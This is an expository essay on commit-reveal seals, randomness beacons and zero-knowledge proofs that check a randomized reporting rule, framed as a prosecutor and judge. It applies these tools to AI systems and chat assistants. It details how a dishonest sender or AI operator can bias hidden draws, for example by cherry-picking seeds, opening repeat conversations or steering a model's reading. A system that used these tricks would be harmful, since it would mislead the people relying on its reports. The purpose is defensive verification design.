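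A judge who saw many opened seals would notice the zeros. But a prosecutor who had read all 100 files could draw 100 random seeds, of which about 43 would be 0, 1 or 2, and assign all of those to innocent defendants. A trusting judge would convict 73 people, 43 of them innocent, and the list of seeds would look random. If the prosecutor seals the seeds before reading the files, he can't assign them this way, and only about 30 of the low seeds go to innocent people.

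The prosecutor therefore has to seal the seed before learning the facts. They also have to seal it before writing the message, since a prosecutor who has already written "guilty" can seal a 0.

A timestamp can show that a hash existed before a message, but not what the prosecutor knew when he published the hash. The operator of an AI system may already have had the file for weeks. The judge's number largely solves this problem, because if she draws it after he has sealed his, the seed is random even if he had already read the file.

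The procedure must still prevent him from choosing among several seals or files. If he publishes two seals for one case and later opens whichever gave the better seed, he regains the secret second flip and, with it, 77 convictions from a trusting judge. The record should allow only one seal per case. It should also fix the contents of the file, for example with a hash from the court clerk, before the judge sends her number. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes NoCherry, a system for auditing private data that provides independent timestamps and receipts that people can check offline.

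*VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same order to check computers that share the work of running a language model. Each computer first publishes a hash of its intermediate results. A hash of all those hashes then determines which results the others inspect, so a computer that faked some of its work can't predict whether that part will be inspected. No computer can be allowed to see the other hashes before publishing its own, because the last to publish could then try slightly different results until the inspection missed the fakes. An inspector could prevent this by adding a random number after all the hashes are published, as the judge does.

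### A version for chat assistants

A chat assistant may have nowhere to keep a secret number between turns, so Kocakir and Ugurdag propose keeping it outside the model. Their Commit-Score-Reveal protocol, published in November 2026 for the game Bulls and Cows, uses a server that the model can call as a tool. The server draws the secret number and a 128-bit salt, stores them in a write-once slot, and returns their hash. The assistant tells the user it has locked a number and gives the first eight characters of the hash, and the app can show the rest. Code on the server scores each guess, and the assistant only passes on the score. At the end, the server releases the number and the salt, the user's app checks them against the hash, and the server deletes the slot.

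The model can't read the slot during the game, so a user can't get it to reveal the number. Kocakir and Ugurdag also consider a simpler option, putting the number in a hidden message to the model. This fixes the number, but the model could still leak it or make mistakes in scoring, and the user would have nothing to check. They argue that companies could build the full protocol with existing tools, but they report no test of it in a live assistant.

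Users should keep the whole hash. Eight hexadecimal characters have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a dishonest server could try new salts until a different number matched the characters the user had kept, which would take an ordinary computer minutes.

To use the protocol for the prosecutor's rule, the server would seal a number for the seed, and its code would apply the reporting rule instead of scoring guesses. The user would also have to contribute a number, because a company that picks the seed by itself can pick the report. In a guessing game, it hardly matters that the company picks the secret, provided it can't change it later. The user's number has to come from the user or an outside source such as a randomness beacon, because if the company's own app generated it, the company would control both numbers.

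The slot would have to belong to the case, not to the conversation. Commit-Score-Reveal seals a new number for every game. If a reporting system sealed a new number for every conversation, an operator could start several conversations about one defendant and deliver the best result, and a judge could get a second draw by opening another chat. The model should also record its reading of the file before the server computes the message, and it should never see the seed. Otherwise, an operator who knew the seed was 5 could instruct the model to read a doubtful file as showing guilt.

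Checking would also be harder, because a judge who learns the seed still doesn't know whether the defendant was guilty. A player, by contrast, knows every guess and can recompute every score once the number is revealed.

### When the sender refuses to open

The prosecutor knows the seed as soon as the judge sends her number, but the judge learns it only if he opens his seal. Blum saw that Alice might dislike the result and claim that Bob's guess had never arrived. If Alice wants heads, she can open the seal when the coin lands heads and hang up when it lands tails. If Bob then flips his own coin instead, she gets heads three quarters of the time. The bias is the excess over one half, which is 1/4. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) gives the same figure for Blum's protocol.

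Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages between two parties can eliminate this bias. Consider a protocol with r rounds, each consisting of one message in each direction, in which honest parties agree on the result with probability 1/2 + ε. One of the parties can then bias the other's result by at least

ε / (4r + 1)

simply by quitting at the right moment. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). That is 5.6 percentage points for two rounds and 1.2 for ten. With 12 rounds or fewer, one of the parties can always shift the odds by more than one point.

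The proof considers the result each party would fall back on if the other quit. Before the parties exchange messages, these two results are independent. By the end they must agree more often than chance, so at some point one party's fallback must start to predict the other's. A cheat can exploit this by checking its own fallback at that point and then quitting either at once or after one more message. Cleve lists 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them achieves that much. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) shows that an even simpler cheat, who considers quitting in only one round fixed in advance, can achieve half that bias.

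More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve describes a protocol that flips r sealed coins and takes the majority. Quitting spoils only one flip, which can change the result only if the others are almost tied, so the bias is on the order of 1/√r. Moran, Naor and Segev later reduced it to the order of 1/r, which, as *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) notes, matches Cleve's bound.

The theorem applies to a party that must end up with a random result even if the other party quits. The judge doesn't need one, because she can treat a missing report as "innocent". If technical faults stop 2% of honest reports, the prosecutor loses about one conviction per 100 defendants under this policy. She must not let him start again with new numbers, because that gives him a second flip. Blum's remedy also avoids a new flip. The parties sign their messages, and a court can order a reluctant party to finish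 the original flip.

The threat of acquittal doesn't deter a prosecutor who sends a false "guilty", gets his conviction and only then refuses to open his commitment, because the judge can no longer change her verdict. He must face some other penalty. Bentov and Kumaresan (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, show how the Bitcoin network can enforce a fine, agreed in advance, on a party that quits after learning the result.

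Suppose a conviction is worth $1,000 to an operator. The operator could put down a deposit and lose it if the seal stays closed past a deadline. A deposit over $1,000 makes refusing to open the seal unprofitable. Deterring an operator who sends a false message and then opens the seal takes a larger deposit, because the lie is detected only if someone learns the truth about the defendant. If that happens in one case in ten, the deposit has to exceed $10,000.

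Another answer is a seal that the receiver can force open. *Timed Commitments* (Boneh and Naor, 2000) proposes one that the receiver forces open by squaring a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines hardly speed it up. At a million squarings per second, 2³⁶ of them would take about 19 hours. The sender knows a shortcut and proves at the time of sealing that the long calculation will produce the sealed value.

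With such a seal, Boneh and Naor can flip a coin with negligible bias in three messages. Alice gains nothing by stopping early, because Bob can recover her bit anyway. They avoid Cleve's limit by assuming reasonably reliable clocks, so that Alice can reject a reply that comes late enough for Bob to have forced the seal open before replying. *Timed Commitments Revisited* (Ambrona, Beunardeau and Toledo, 2023) offers a simpler definition and two newer constructions.

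The judge could start squaring as soon as she receives the seal, so the calculation would have to take longer than the period in which she can change the verdict. If defendants can appeal for a year, it would have to take more than a year, even on computers faster than any that exist now.

*Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) avoids fines and forced opening by using the hash that sealed a participant's number in the seed if the participant doesn't reveal the number. By itself, this would let the participant compare two seeds and choose the better one, so the seed also includes a blockchain value that nobody knows until the deadline. This suits a lottery, but it would let the judge learn the prosecutor's seed before her verdict.

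### What the opening reveals

A prosecutor who reveals every sealed seed still has to wait until the judge can't act on what she learns from it. The table shows how each combination of message and seed would affect a judge who trusts the report, and which combinations would prove that the prosecutor broke the rule.

| Message | Opened seed | What a trusting judge concludes | When it proves a breach |
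|---|---|---|---|
| "guilty" | 0, 1 or 2 | Her belief in guilt falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | Never, because the rule gives this word in both states |
| "guilty" | 3 to 6 | The defendant is certainly guilty | If the defendant turns out to be innocent |
| "innocent" | 0, 1 or 2 | The prosecutor broke the rule | Always |
| "innocent" | 3 to 6 | Nothing new | If the defendant turns out to be guilty |

The seals should stay closed until the last appeal is over. If they open earlier, the convicted people with low seeds, about 43 in 60, can appeal, and the judge will acquit them. Similarly, an AI shopping assistant's seals should stay closed until the customer can no longer return the product. Even after the last appeal, opening the court's seals publicly could affect people's lives, because an employer who looked up one of those 43 people would learn that there was a 70% chance they were innocent.

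Opening the seed proves a breach by itself only if the prosecutor reported "innocent" with a low seed, which he has no reason to do. He is tempted to cheat when the defendant is innocent and the seed is 3 or more. If he then reports "guilty", the opened seed looks like proof of guilt until someone establishes that the defendant is innocent.

An auditor with access to the case file could help with both problems. The prosecutor would open the seal only to the auditor, who would tell the judge whether the report followed the rule. Since every honest report passes, the judge would learn nothing about the seed from a pass. She could get the answer before her verdict, when she can still acquit the defendant if the report fails. She would have to trust the auditor, unless a zero-knowledge proof took the auditor's place.

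## Public randomness beacons

In 2000, NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which computers use to build keys for digital signatures. Each curve came with a seed, which anyone could hash to confirm that it led to the published curve. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), never explained where they came from. Critics worried that the agency had tried huge numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that they had some reason to worry, because the NSA did plant a backdoor in a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

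*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models the problem as a game. An authority called Jerry generates a curve and supporting data, such as a seed, and the public accepts the curve if they pass an agreed test. The test covers only what Jerry submits, so it can't show how many curves he threw away first. Similarly, a judge who replays only the prosecutor's final run can't tell how many earlier runs the prosecutor threw away.

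According to the usual story, an NSA mathematician made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the wording. In October 2026, a team at Anthropic using its Claude model found that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure. The seed for P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, was the 1,842nd tried after the generator was started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

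Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had picked its favorite second in 1997 or 1998 and its favorite among the first 16 usable seeds, it would have had only about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options. The attack critics had described needed 70 bits. About half of the usable seeds were never used in a standard, including one that came up before P-256's in the same run, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped them.

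The NSA could have avoided 26 years of suspicion by announcing that it would use the first suitable seed computed from a public random number to be released the next day. Randomness beacons publish such numbers.

### How beacons make their numbers

In 1983, the computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed beacons, trusted sources that broadcast a random whole number at regular intervals. He described how two people could use a beacon to sign a contract from a distance with little risk that only one of them would be bound. Beacon operators call each number a pulse or a round.

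NIST runs a beacon that uses hardware generators to publish a pulse of 512 random bits every minute. It signs every pulse and includes the hash of the previous one, so it can't change an old pulse without changing all the later ones. Each pulse also contains the hash of the random value that will go into the next. NIST, and anyone who has broken into its machines, therefore knows that value at least a minute before everyone else. NIST could also generate several values and keep the one it liked, and neither the signature nor the chain of hashes would reveal this. Users therefore have to trust NIST, which once made the backdoored random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG a standard.

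The drand beacon spreads that trust over a group of companies, universities and other organizations. They share one private signing key, which none of them holds in full. In a simplified version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member knows one other point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, but one alone gives no information about the height. The real scheme uses more complicated curves, so that producing a signature takes more members, typically just over half.

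In drand's fastest version, a large enough group of members signs the current round number every three seconds, and the hash of their joint signature is the pulse. The members can't choose a pulse because they use BLS signatures, which allow only one valid signature for each message under a given key, whichever members take part. If enough of them conspired, they could compute every future pulse in advance, and if enough refused to sign, they could stop the beacon.

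The Ethereum blockchain produces random numbers through a process called RANDAO. Its validators are computers whose owners have put down a deposit. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum selects one validator to add a block of transactions. That validator also signs the number of the current epoch, a period of 32 turns, and Ethereum mixes the hash of the signature into a running value. Validators can't choose their contributions, but they can withhold them by skipping their turn and losing the reward.

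The last validator in an epoch can compute the final value with and without its own contribution, then choose between the two. A prosecutor who controlled that validator would have his secret second flip. If he controlled the last two, he could choose among four values, which would raise an innocent defendant's chance of "guilty" from 43% to 89%. A prosecutor who owned 1% of the validators would have the last turn in only about 1% of epochs. But Ethereum reveals the order of turns a few minutes ahead, so he could file a case just before an epoch that suited him. To prevent this, the reporting rule should use a value from an hour or so after the filing.

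### Turning a public number into a secret seed

The judge can look up the pulse, so it can't serve as the seed by itself. NIST warns people not to use its pulses as secret keys. The prosecutor must combine the pulse with a secret in a way that leaves him no choice over the resulting seed.

Michael Rabin, Silvio Micali and Salil Vadhan introduced verifiable random functions in 1999. With such a function, the owner of a secret key can turn any input into a random-looking output and prove that the output is correct. Nobody else can compute the output, and each input has only one correct output.

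RSA is a widely used system based on multiplying two primes. In a small example, the prosecutor publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. If the input is 9, he raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 15. Anyone can check this by cubing 15 to get 3,375 and dividing by 33, which leaves the original 9. No other remainder passes the check. The judge could find the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so a real key replaces 33 with a number hundreds of digits long.

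To get a seed from 0 to 6, the prosecutor divides 15 by 7 and keeps the remainder, which is 1. In practice he would hash the 15 first to spread the seeds evenly. Publishing 33 and 3 ahead of time fixes his secret number, 7, so he has no control over the seed once the input is set.

In the commit-reveal procedure, where the judge supplies a number, an outsider can't tell whether she picked it honestly or made it up with the prosecutor afterwards. A pulse from a public beacon avoids this problem. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about proofs that a company trained a model without exposing people's data. If the random numbers in the paper's protocol come from a trusted public source, anyone can check the record. Auditors can also use a pulse to choose which of a company's model runs to inspect. A beacon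 also helps when the receiver's only software comes from the sender, as with a shopping assistant's app.

### One report, step by step

The prize-drawing site *Random winners anyone can check* locks the list of entries, publishes its hash, and uses the first drand round at least five minutes later to pick the winners. Its sample drawing locks at 10:45 and uses round 34,468,412, due at 10:50. The prosecutor could follow the same schedule, with the small key from the example above.

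| Time (UTC) | Step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A month earlier | The prosecutor registers his reporting rule and public key with the court | 33 and 3 |
| 10:45 | The clerk issues the next case number and records salted hashes of the case file and of the prosecutor's finding | Case 58, "innocent" |
| 10:50 | drand publishes the first round at least five minutes later | Round 34,468,412 |
| 10:51 | The prosecutor hashes the pulse together with the case number | 9 |
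| 10:51 | He applies his secret key | 15, so the seed is 1 |
| 10:52 | He applies the rule and sends the message | "guilty" |
| After the last appeal | He publishes the output and opens the recorded hashes | 15 |
| After the last appeal | The judge computes the input, cubes 15, and checks the seed against the rule | 9, and a seed of 1 gives "guilty" |

(The 9 stands in for a hash, which would be a very long number.) The prosecutor never reveals the 7, so the seeds in his other cases stay hidden and he can use the same key in every case. The court would still need a penalty for a prosecutor who refuses to publish the 15 or claims to have lost his key.

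### Choosing the pulse, the case number or the key

The prosecutor may be able to choose the input, even though he can't change the output for a given input. Suppose the rule required only "a drand round from that morning". New rounds appear every three seconds, so within 30 seconds he could choose from ten. The chance that none of them gives an innocent defendant a seed of 0, 1 or 2 is (4/7)¹⁰, or about 0.4%, so he could get "guilty" almost every time.

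The rule must therefore identify a single pulse before anyone can know its value, as the five-minute rule does. It must also specify what happens if the beacon is down. Otherwise, the prosecutor could decide after the fact whether to wait for it or switch to another. The clerk's clock must determine the time of filing, because a prosecutor who could backdate a filing could pick a pulse he had already seen.

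He can also manipulate the seed if he numbers the case himself after seeing the pulse, by trying 58, 59, 60 and so on until the seed suits him. Even if he has to use each number from 1 to 100 exactly once, he can give the numbers with low seeds to innocent defendants, just as he can match sealed seeds to files he has already read. The clerk should therefore assign the numbers in order, before the pulse. A hash of the case file also works as the number, but only if the file is final before the pulse, since adding even a space would change the hash.

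A third trick is to open several cases about the same matter. If the prosecutor files three times against one innocent defendant, he gets three seeds, and the chance that at least one leads to "guilty" is 81%. He then keeps a case that did and drops the other two. The clerk can stop this by checking for duplicates and giving a repeated filing its original number and pulse. The function then returns the same output, so neither the prosecutor nor the judge can get a second draw by asking again.

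A single case is harder to define for an AI system than for a court. A court case has one defendant and one charge, but a shopper may ask an assistant about the same camera in five ways, and an operator could treat these as five cases or as one. The operator would need to define the cases in advance, perhaps as one per customer and product. A public list of case numbers would also help, if the receiver treats every number without a report as bad news for the sender.

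If the prosecutor knows the pulses when he registers his key, he can also choose a key that gives the results he wants. About one key in 4,800 gives "guilty" for all of ten particular innocent defendants, and a computer can test that many keys in minutes. To get "guilty" for all 70 innocent defendants in 100, he would have to try more than 10²⁵ keys. He therefore has to register the key before anyone can predict the pulses, and any replacement key should apply only to cases filed some time later.

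He could also benefit from a faulty RSA key. If he registered 33 and 5 instead of 33 and 3, then 1, 4, 16, 25 and 31 would all pass the check for an input of 1, because the fifth power of each leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. He could then pick whichever led to the seed he wanted. The court can rule this out by requiring the second number to be a prime larger than the first.

These safeguards fail if the prosecutor can predict the beacon, perhaps because a friend helps run it. He can reduce the judge's suspicion by hashing pulses from several beacons together, since he would then have to predict all of them. The order matters, because whoever publishes last may be able to adjust their value to the others. Suppose the rule combines NIST's 10:50 pulse with a drand round from 10:51. NIST has to publish before it can see the drand value, and drand's members can't choose theirs. In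 the reverse order, a dishonest NIST employee could wait for the drand round and then try different values, if NIST had not already sealed its value in the previous pulse.

Mixing also limits the damage from someone who can influence a beacon but doesn't have the prosecutor's key. The owner of Ethereum's last validator can choose between two values, but without the key they can't tell which one leads to "guilty", so they can exploit the choice only by working with the prosecutor.

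### What the December 2026 findings put at risk

In their joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they had found lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Critics of the NSA's seeds suspected a different kind of problem, that somebody had chosen a bad curve. The statement doesn't name any algorithm or mention beacons, so it can't settle whether drand or Ethereum's random numbers are safe, but it is possible to work out what would happen if they weren't.

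| Part of the procedure | What it relies on | What someone gains by working out the private key |
|---|---|---|
| NIST pulse | Hardware randomness, with an RSA signature | They can forge pulses but can't predict real ones |
| drand pulse | BLS signatures under one shared key | They can compute all future pulses but can't change them |
| Ethereum's RANDAO | A BLS key for each validator | They can compute the contributions of the validators whose keys they have broken |
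| Verifiable random function | The prosecutor's RSA or elliptic-curve key | The judge could compute his seeds, but he still couldn't change them |
| Salted-hash seal | A hash function | Nothing, because there is no private key |

If drand's shared key were broken, someone could again choose their own key to suit the pulses, even if they had to register it a month or a year earlier. Giving the members new shares wouldn't fix this because the shared key would stay the same, so they would have to start a new chain with a new key.

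Most of the public evidence about which systems are affected is indirect. On December 2, the NSA told operators of sensitive US systems to check for a list of older methods. Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) notes that the list omits RSA but includes "pairing-based cryptography", which covers BLS signatures. He infers that someone has found a way to attack elliptic curves of about 256 bits with ordinary computers. BLS12-381, the curve behind Ethereum's validator signatures and drand's main chains, falls in that range despite its name, because the number that matters for its security has 255 bits.

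The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, cited in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), objects that P-256's absence from the NSA's approved list is weak evidence of a new attack, because the NSA dropped it a decade ago. int08h found no public paper that establishes whether verifiable random functions and BLS signatures are affected. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare helped found drand and was briefed on the findings, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. If RSA is affected, the signatures on NIST's pulses are in doubt as well.

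The Ethereum Foundation has come closest to giving a warning as a beacon's own operator. On December 6, it said that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy apps, but that the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, identifies the system as a curve called BN254. The beacon drand has also offered a chain that uses BN254, which makes its rounds cheaper to check on Ethereum, but a prosecutor should not rely on that chain.

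Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin went further, saying that BLS12-381 was no longer in a "comfortable security range" and that governments might be able to break it. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* adds that Ethereum has not yet chosen a replacement or set a deadline. A company that wants to sell more cameras probably couldn't carry out such an attack, but a government that runs its own AI adviser might. That government might also run one of the other beacons in the mix, so the safest mix includes a number from the judge.

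Hash functions look much safer. According to the joint statement, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, including the common SHA-256, so a serious weakness in SHA-256 would have affected it. NIST (2026) also said on December 3 that it remained confident in these standards, though Soghoian points out that it seemed to be responding to research Anthropic had already published, not to the secret findings. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that Ethereum's researchers also chose in November to base its post-quantum upgrade on a hash function it already uses.

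Seals that don't use hashes may be less secure. For example, the price-sealing method that Canetti and colleagues describe would stop binding the seller if she could solve the mathematical problem behind it. A salted hash doesn't depend on that problem.

The prosecutor can also replace the verifiable random function with hashes, by using the commit-reveal procedure with a pulse in place of the judge's number. He seals a fresh secret for each case before the pulse, and afterward hashes the secret, the pulse and the case number together to get the seed. He can seal thousands of secrets at once by hashing the seals in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash is left to publish. To open one case, he reveals its secret, its salt and the few hashes that connect its seal to the published hash.

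## Proving that a hidden draw was honest

With a sealed seed, the judge has to give her verdict before she can check the draw, so a false "guilty" has already won the prosecutor a conviction by the time he opens the seal. If he opened it earlier, she would convict only about 17 people. She would be better off with a proof attached to the report. The proof would have to show that the reported word follows from the rule, while revealing no more about the seed or the state than the word already does.

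Statisticians face the same problem with differential privacy, a method of publishing figures about a group without exposing its members. A curator who holds everyone's records adds random noise to each figure before publishing it. Changing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The noise must stay secret because anyone who knew it could subtract it.

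Secret noise also gives a dishonest curator an excuse. Biswas and Cormode imagine a poll on pizza toppings in which the curator shifts the result toward pineapple and blames the noise for any discrepancy. The prosecutor has the same excuse for reporting an innocent defendant as "guilty", since his rule does so 3/7 of the time. Honest curators come under suspicion too. In 2021 Alabama sued over the US census's use of differential privacy, citing the inaccuracies it introduced.

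### Flipping a bit inside a seal

Biswas and Cormode build the noise from single bits. For each one, the curator picks a secret bit and commits to it without revealing it. A coin toss that both sides can see then decides whether the bit is kept or flipped. If the coin is fair, the resulting bit is fair too, however the curator picked the original, and only the curator knows its value.

The prosecutor and the judge already make a seed in much the same way by adding their numbers, but the prosecutor has to open his seal before the judge can check anything. Biswas and Cormode avoid this with Pedersen commitments, which are seals that allow arithmetic. To seal a value v with a salt s, the curator multiplies g^v by h^s, where g and h are public numbers, then divides by a large prime and publishes the remainder. Multiplying two of these seals gives a seal of the sum of their values, so a reader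 can calculate with the values without seeing them.

Here is one bit, with the small prime 23, g = 2 and h = 3:

1. The curator picks the bit 1 and the salt 5. Then 2¹ × 3⁵ = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the seal is 3.
2. The public coin says that the bit must change, so the new bit is 1 − 1 = 0.
3. The reader makes the same change to the seal. She takes 2, which is a seal of 1 with a salt of 0, and divides it by 3. In this arithmetic the answer is 16, because 3 × 16 = 48 leaves a remainder of 2.
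4. The curator can open the 16 as a 0. The salt is now −5, which is the same as 6 because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, and 3⁶ = 729 does leave a remainder of 16.

The reader now has a correct seal of the new bit but doesn't know the bit. The original seal doesn't help her work it out, since sealing a 0 with a salt of 1 would also have given 3.

To publish a noisy count, the curator makes many of these bits and adds them to the true count. The reader multiplies the seals of all the bits and all the records to get a seal of the noisy total, which is the only seal the curator opens.

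A curator could still cheat by sealing something other than a bit. A sealed 500 would add 500 to the count, or subtract 499 if the coin changed it. The curator therefore has to prove that each seal holds either 0 or 1 without revealing which.

Proving that a hidden draw was honest takes a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose the prosecutor wants to convince the judge that he knows the power s for which a seal C equals h^s, which would mean that C holds a 0. He picks a random number k and sends her h^k. She replies with a random challenge, e. He answers with z = k + e × s, and she checks that h^z equals h^k × C^e. If he doesn't know s, he has almost no chance of answering correctly when he can't predict e. But if he knew e in advance, he could fake the exchange by choosing z first and then working out what to send in place of h^k.

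The proof that a seal holds a bit, called an OR proof, uses this trick. The prosecutor runs two exchanges together, one for 0 and one for 1 (using C divided by g for 1). The judge sends a single number, and the prosecutor must choose two challenges that add up to it. He can pick one challenge in advance and fake that exchange. Her number then fixes the other challenge, which he can answer only if he knows the salt. The two exchanges look alike to her, so she learns only that the seal holds a bit.

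In Biswas and Cormode's tests on a Mac, a count across a million records took about 19 seconds of computing in total, mostly to make and check OR proofs.

Biswas and Cormode also prove that no such scheme can withstand unlimited computing power on both sides. If two parties could make a fair bit that only one of them knows, they could turn it into a fair public coin by having that party reveal it. But an earlier theorem shows that if no computation is too hard, one of the two can push the chance of a given result from 50% to almost 71%, even if neither may quit early. (Cleve's limit applies only if they can quit.)

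The scheme must therefore rely on a hard computation to protect one side or the other. Pedersen commitments keep the value secret even if someone solves the hard problem, since each seal could hold any value, but a sender who solved it could change the value. This suits the prosecutor's case because his seeds may have to stay secret for decades, whereas he only has to be unable to change them until the judge has checked the proof.

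### What counts as cheating on a random draw

A random rule has no single correct output, which makes cheating hard to define. *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms* (Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) objects that Biswas and Cormode's definition treats such a rule as if it always gave the same output. The definition requires the receiver to catch any output that differs from the rule's own, and no protocol with a single curator can meet that requirement.

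Bell and colleagues instead measure how far a sender strays from the rule by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the promised and actual probabilities of each outcome. In what they call a certified probabilistic mechanism, the receiver rejects with a probability equal to this distance, up to a negligible error. The protocol must also keep the sender's data hidden from a receiver who cheats.

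Suppose the prosecutor deliberately spoils the proof whenever an innocent defendant draws "innocent":

| Outcome for an innocent defendant | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| "guilty" | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| "innocent" | 4/7 | 0 |
| Failed proof | 0 | 4/7 |

The distance is half of 0 + 4/7 + 4/7, or 4/7, and the judge rejects equally often.

Under this definition, a sender can make a message rarer than promised by withholding it, but can't make it noticeably more common. If the prosecutor seals true findings and gets one draw per case, at most 3/7 of innocent defendants can receive a "guilty" report with a valid proof. The judge can therefore convict on such a report.

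Honest participants never fail the check unless a computer malfunctions. Bell and colleagues suggest setting a small tolerance for failures and ending all dealings with a curator who exceeds it.

Their main tool is a random variable commitment, a seal holding a value that both sides know was drawn from an agreed distribution but only the sender learns. The receiver gets proof of this immediately and never sees the result, whereas in Blum's coin flip Bob has no proof until Alice shows him the result. For one bit, the protocol takes three messages. The sender sends the seal and the start of the OR proof, the receiver replies with her coin and her challenge, and the sender completes the proof.

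### Why the coin must come from outside

The receiver has to be online to send her coin and challenge. Cryptographers often remove this requirement with the Fiat-Shamir method, in which the sender computes the challenge by hashing his first message. This works for the OR proof, because a sender whose seal doesn't hold a bit would need more attempts than he could feasibly make to find a challenge he could answer.

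Bell and colleagues prove that the method can't replace the coin. If the coin came from a hash of the prosecutor's seal, he could compute the coin himself and try new salts until he liked the result, and the final proof would still be valid. The theorem covers every certified probabilistic mechanism whose outcome isn't fixed in advance.

The coin must therefore come after the seal, from either the judge or a public randomness beacon. Bell and colleagues suggest NIST's beacon, which would let people outside the exchange check the record.

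They also describe a public registrar, a third party that supplies the coins for a whole batch of seals and then answers readers' requests without learning the data. A court clerk could do this job. The clerk could accept the seals in advance but should supply the coins only after recording the file, because a prosecutor who knew the next few seeds could again match the low ones to innocent defendants.

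*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a certificate that lets a reader check, without a live exchange, that the published result of a learning algorithm is valid for her own data. If the algorithm asks k questions, each depending on earlier answers, the number of samples the learner needs grows roughly with √k, while the number the reader needs grows only with log k. For some randomized algorithms, a hash can supply the random numbers, because the reader only wants a valid result. The judge also needs to know that the prosecutor didn't choose among several valid results, which the certificate doesn't show.

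### Proving the prosecutor's report

Zero-knowledge tools handle fixed functions of whole numbers, so designers treat randomness as an input, as in f(state, seed). *PAC to the Future* (2026) therefore computes its noise from a seed. Other methods had problems with limited precision, so *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) builds noise from fair coin flips, using random numbers that the surveyor and the respondent create together.

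The prosecutor's f has only two states and seven seeds, so Pedersen commitments and OR proofs are enough for him to prove that he followed it. Here is one way, using the same numbers as the commit-reveal example.

1. He seals his finding as a bit, 1 for guilty or 0 for innocent. Here it is 0.
2. He seals a list of seven bits, in positions 0 to 6, with a single 1 at the position of his secret number, 5. He gives an OR proof for each seal, and opens the product of the seven seals to show that the bits add up to 1.
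3. The judge or a beacon supplies the number 4. Everyone moves the seals four places along the list, going back to 0 after 6. The 1 lands in position 2, so the seed is 2.
4. The judge multiplies the seals now in positions 0, 1 and 2. The product is a seal of 1 if the seed is low and of 0 if it is high. She multiplies this by the sealed finding.
5. The prosecutor sends his word. For "innocent", he opens the combined seal to show that it holds 0. For "guilty", he proves that it holds 1 or 2.

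The combined seal holds 0 only if the defendant is innocent and the seed is 3 or more, which is the only case where the rule gives "innocent". The proof for "guilty" is an OR proof with 1 and 2 in place of 0 and 1. In the example, the seal holds 0 + 1 = 1, but a guilty defendant would also produce a 1 with a high seed, or a 2 with a low seed. The judge can't tell these cases apart, so her belief in guilt is 0.5 and she convicts.

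She has now checked the draw before giving her verdict. A prosecutor who reports "guilty" when the combined seal holds 0 can't produce the proof, so he gets no conviction, and the court doesn't need a large deposit to deter him from refusing to open a seal later. The seeds can also stay sealed permanently, which avoids the appeals and the harm to reputations that opening them could cause.

The "guilty" report needs nine OR proofs. In a test on 7,000 census records, Bell and colleagues generated many hundreds of sealed random bits, each with its own OR proof, in about half a second. At that rate, the prosecutor's proof would take less than ten milliseconds. Their program took over two minutes to prepare the census data, then answered a query in 1.9 milliseconds. The final check took 0.038 milliseconds.

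That software uses Curve25519, and Valsorda believes someone can now attack elliptic curves of about that size. A prosecutor who could do so could open his seals however he liked. A court could instead use a zero-knowledge proof that relies only on hash functions, although the proof would be longer.

### Larger rules and signed inputs

Bell and colleagues' construction produces fair bits and sums of them. *Random Variable Commitments for Any Sampleable Distribution, and a Certified Laplace Mechanism* (Meisingseth, Rechberger and Schmid, 2025) extends it to coins with any bias, so a sender could seal a 3/7 coin directly. The paper proves that random variable commitments exist for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, if the mathematical problem behind Pedersen commitments is hard.

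The sender could use a lookup table for rules with many states and messages. *Noisette* (Pang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses lookup tables to certify noise drawn from any discrete distribution. It reports running times and data transfers orders of magnitude lower than those of the best earlier methods.

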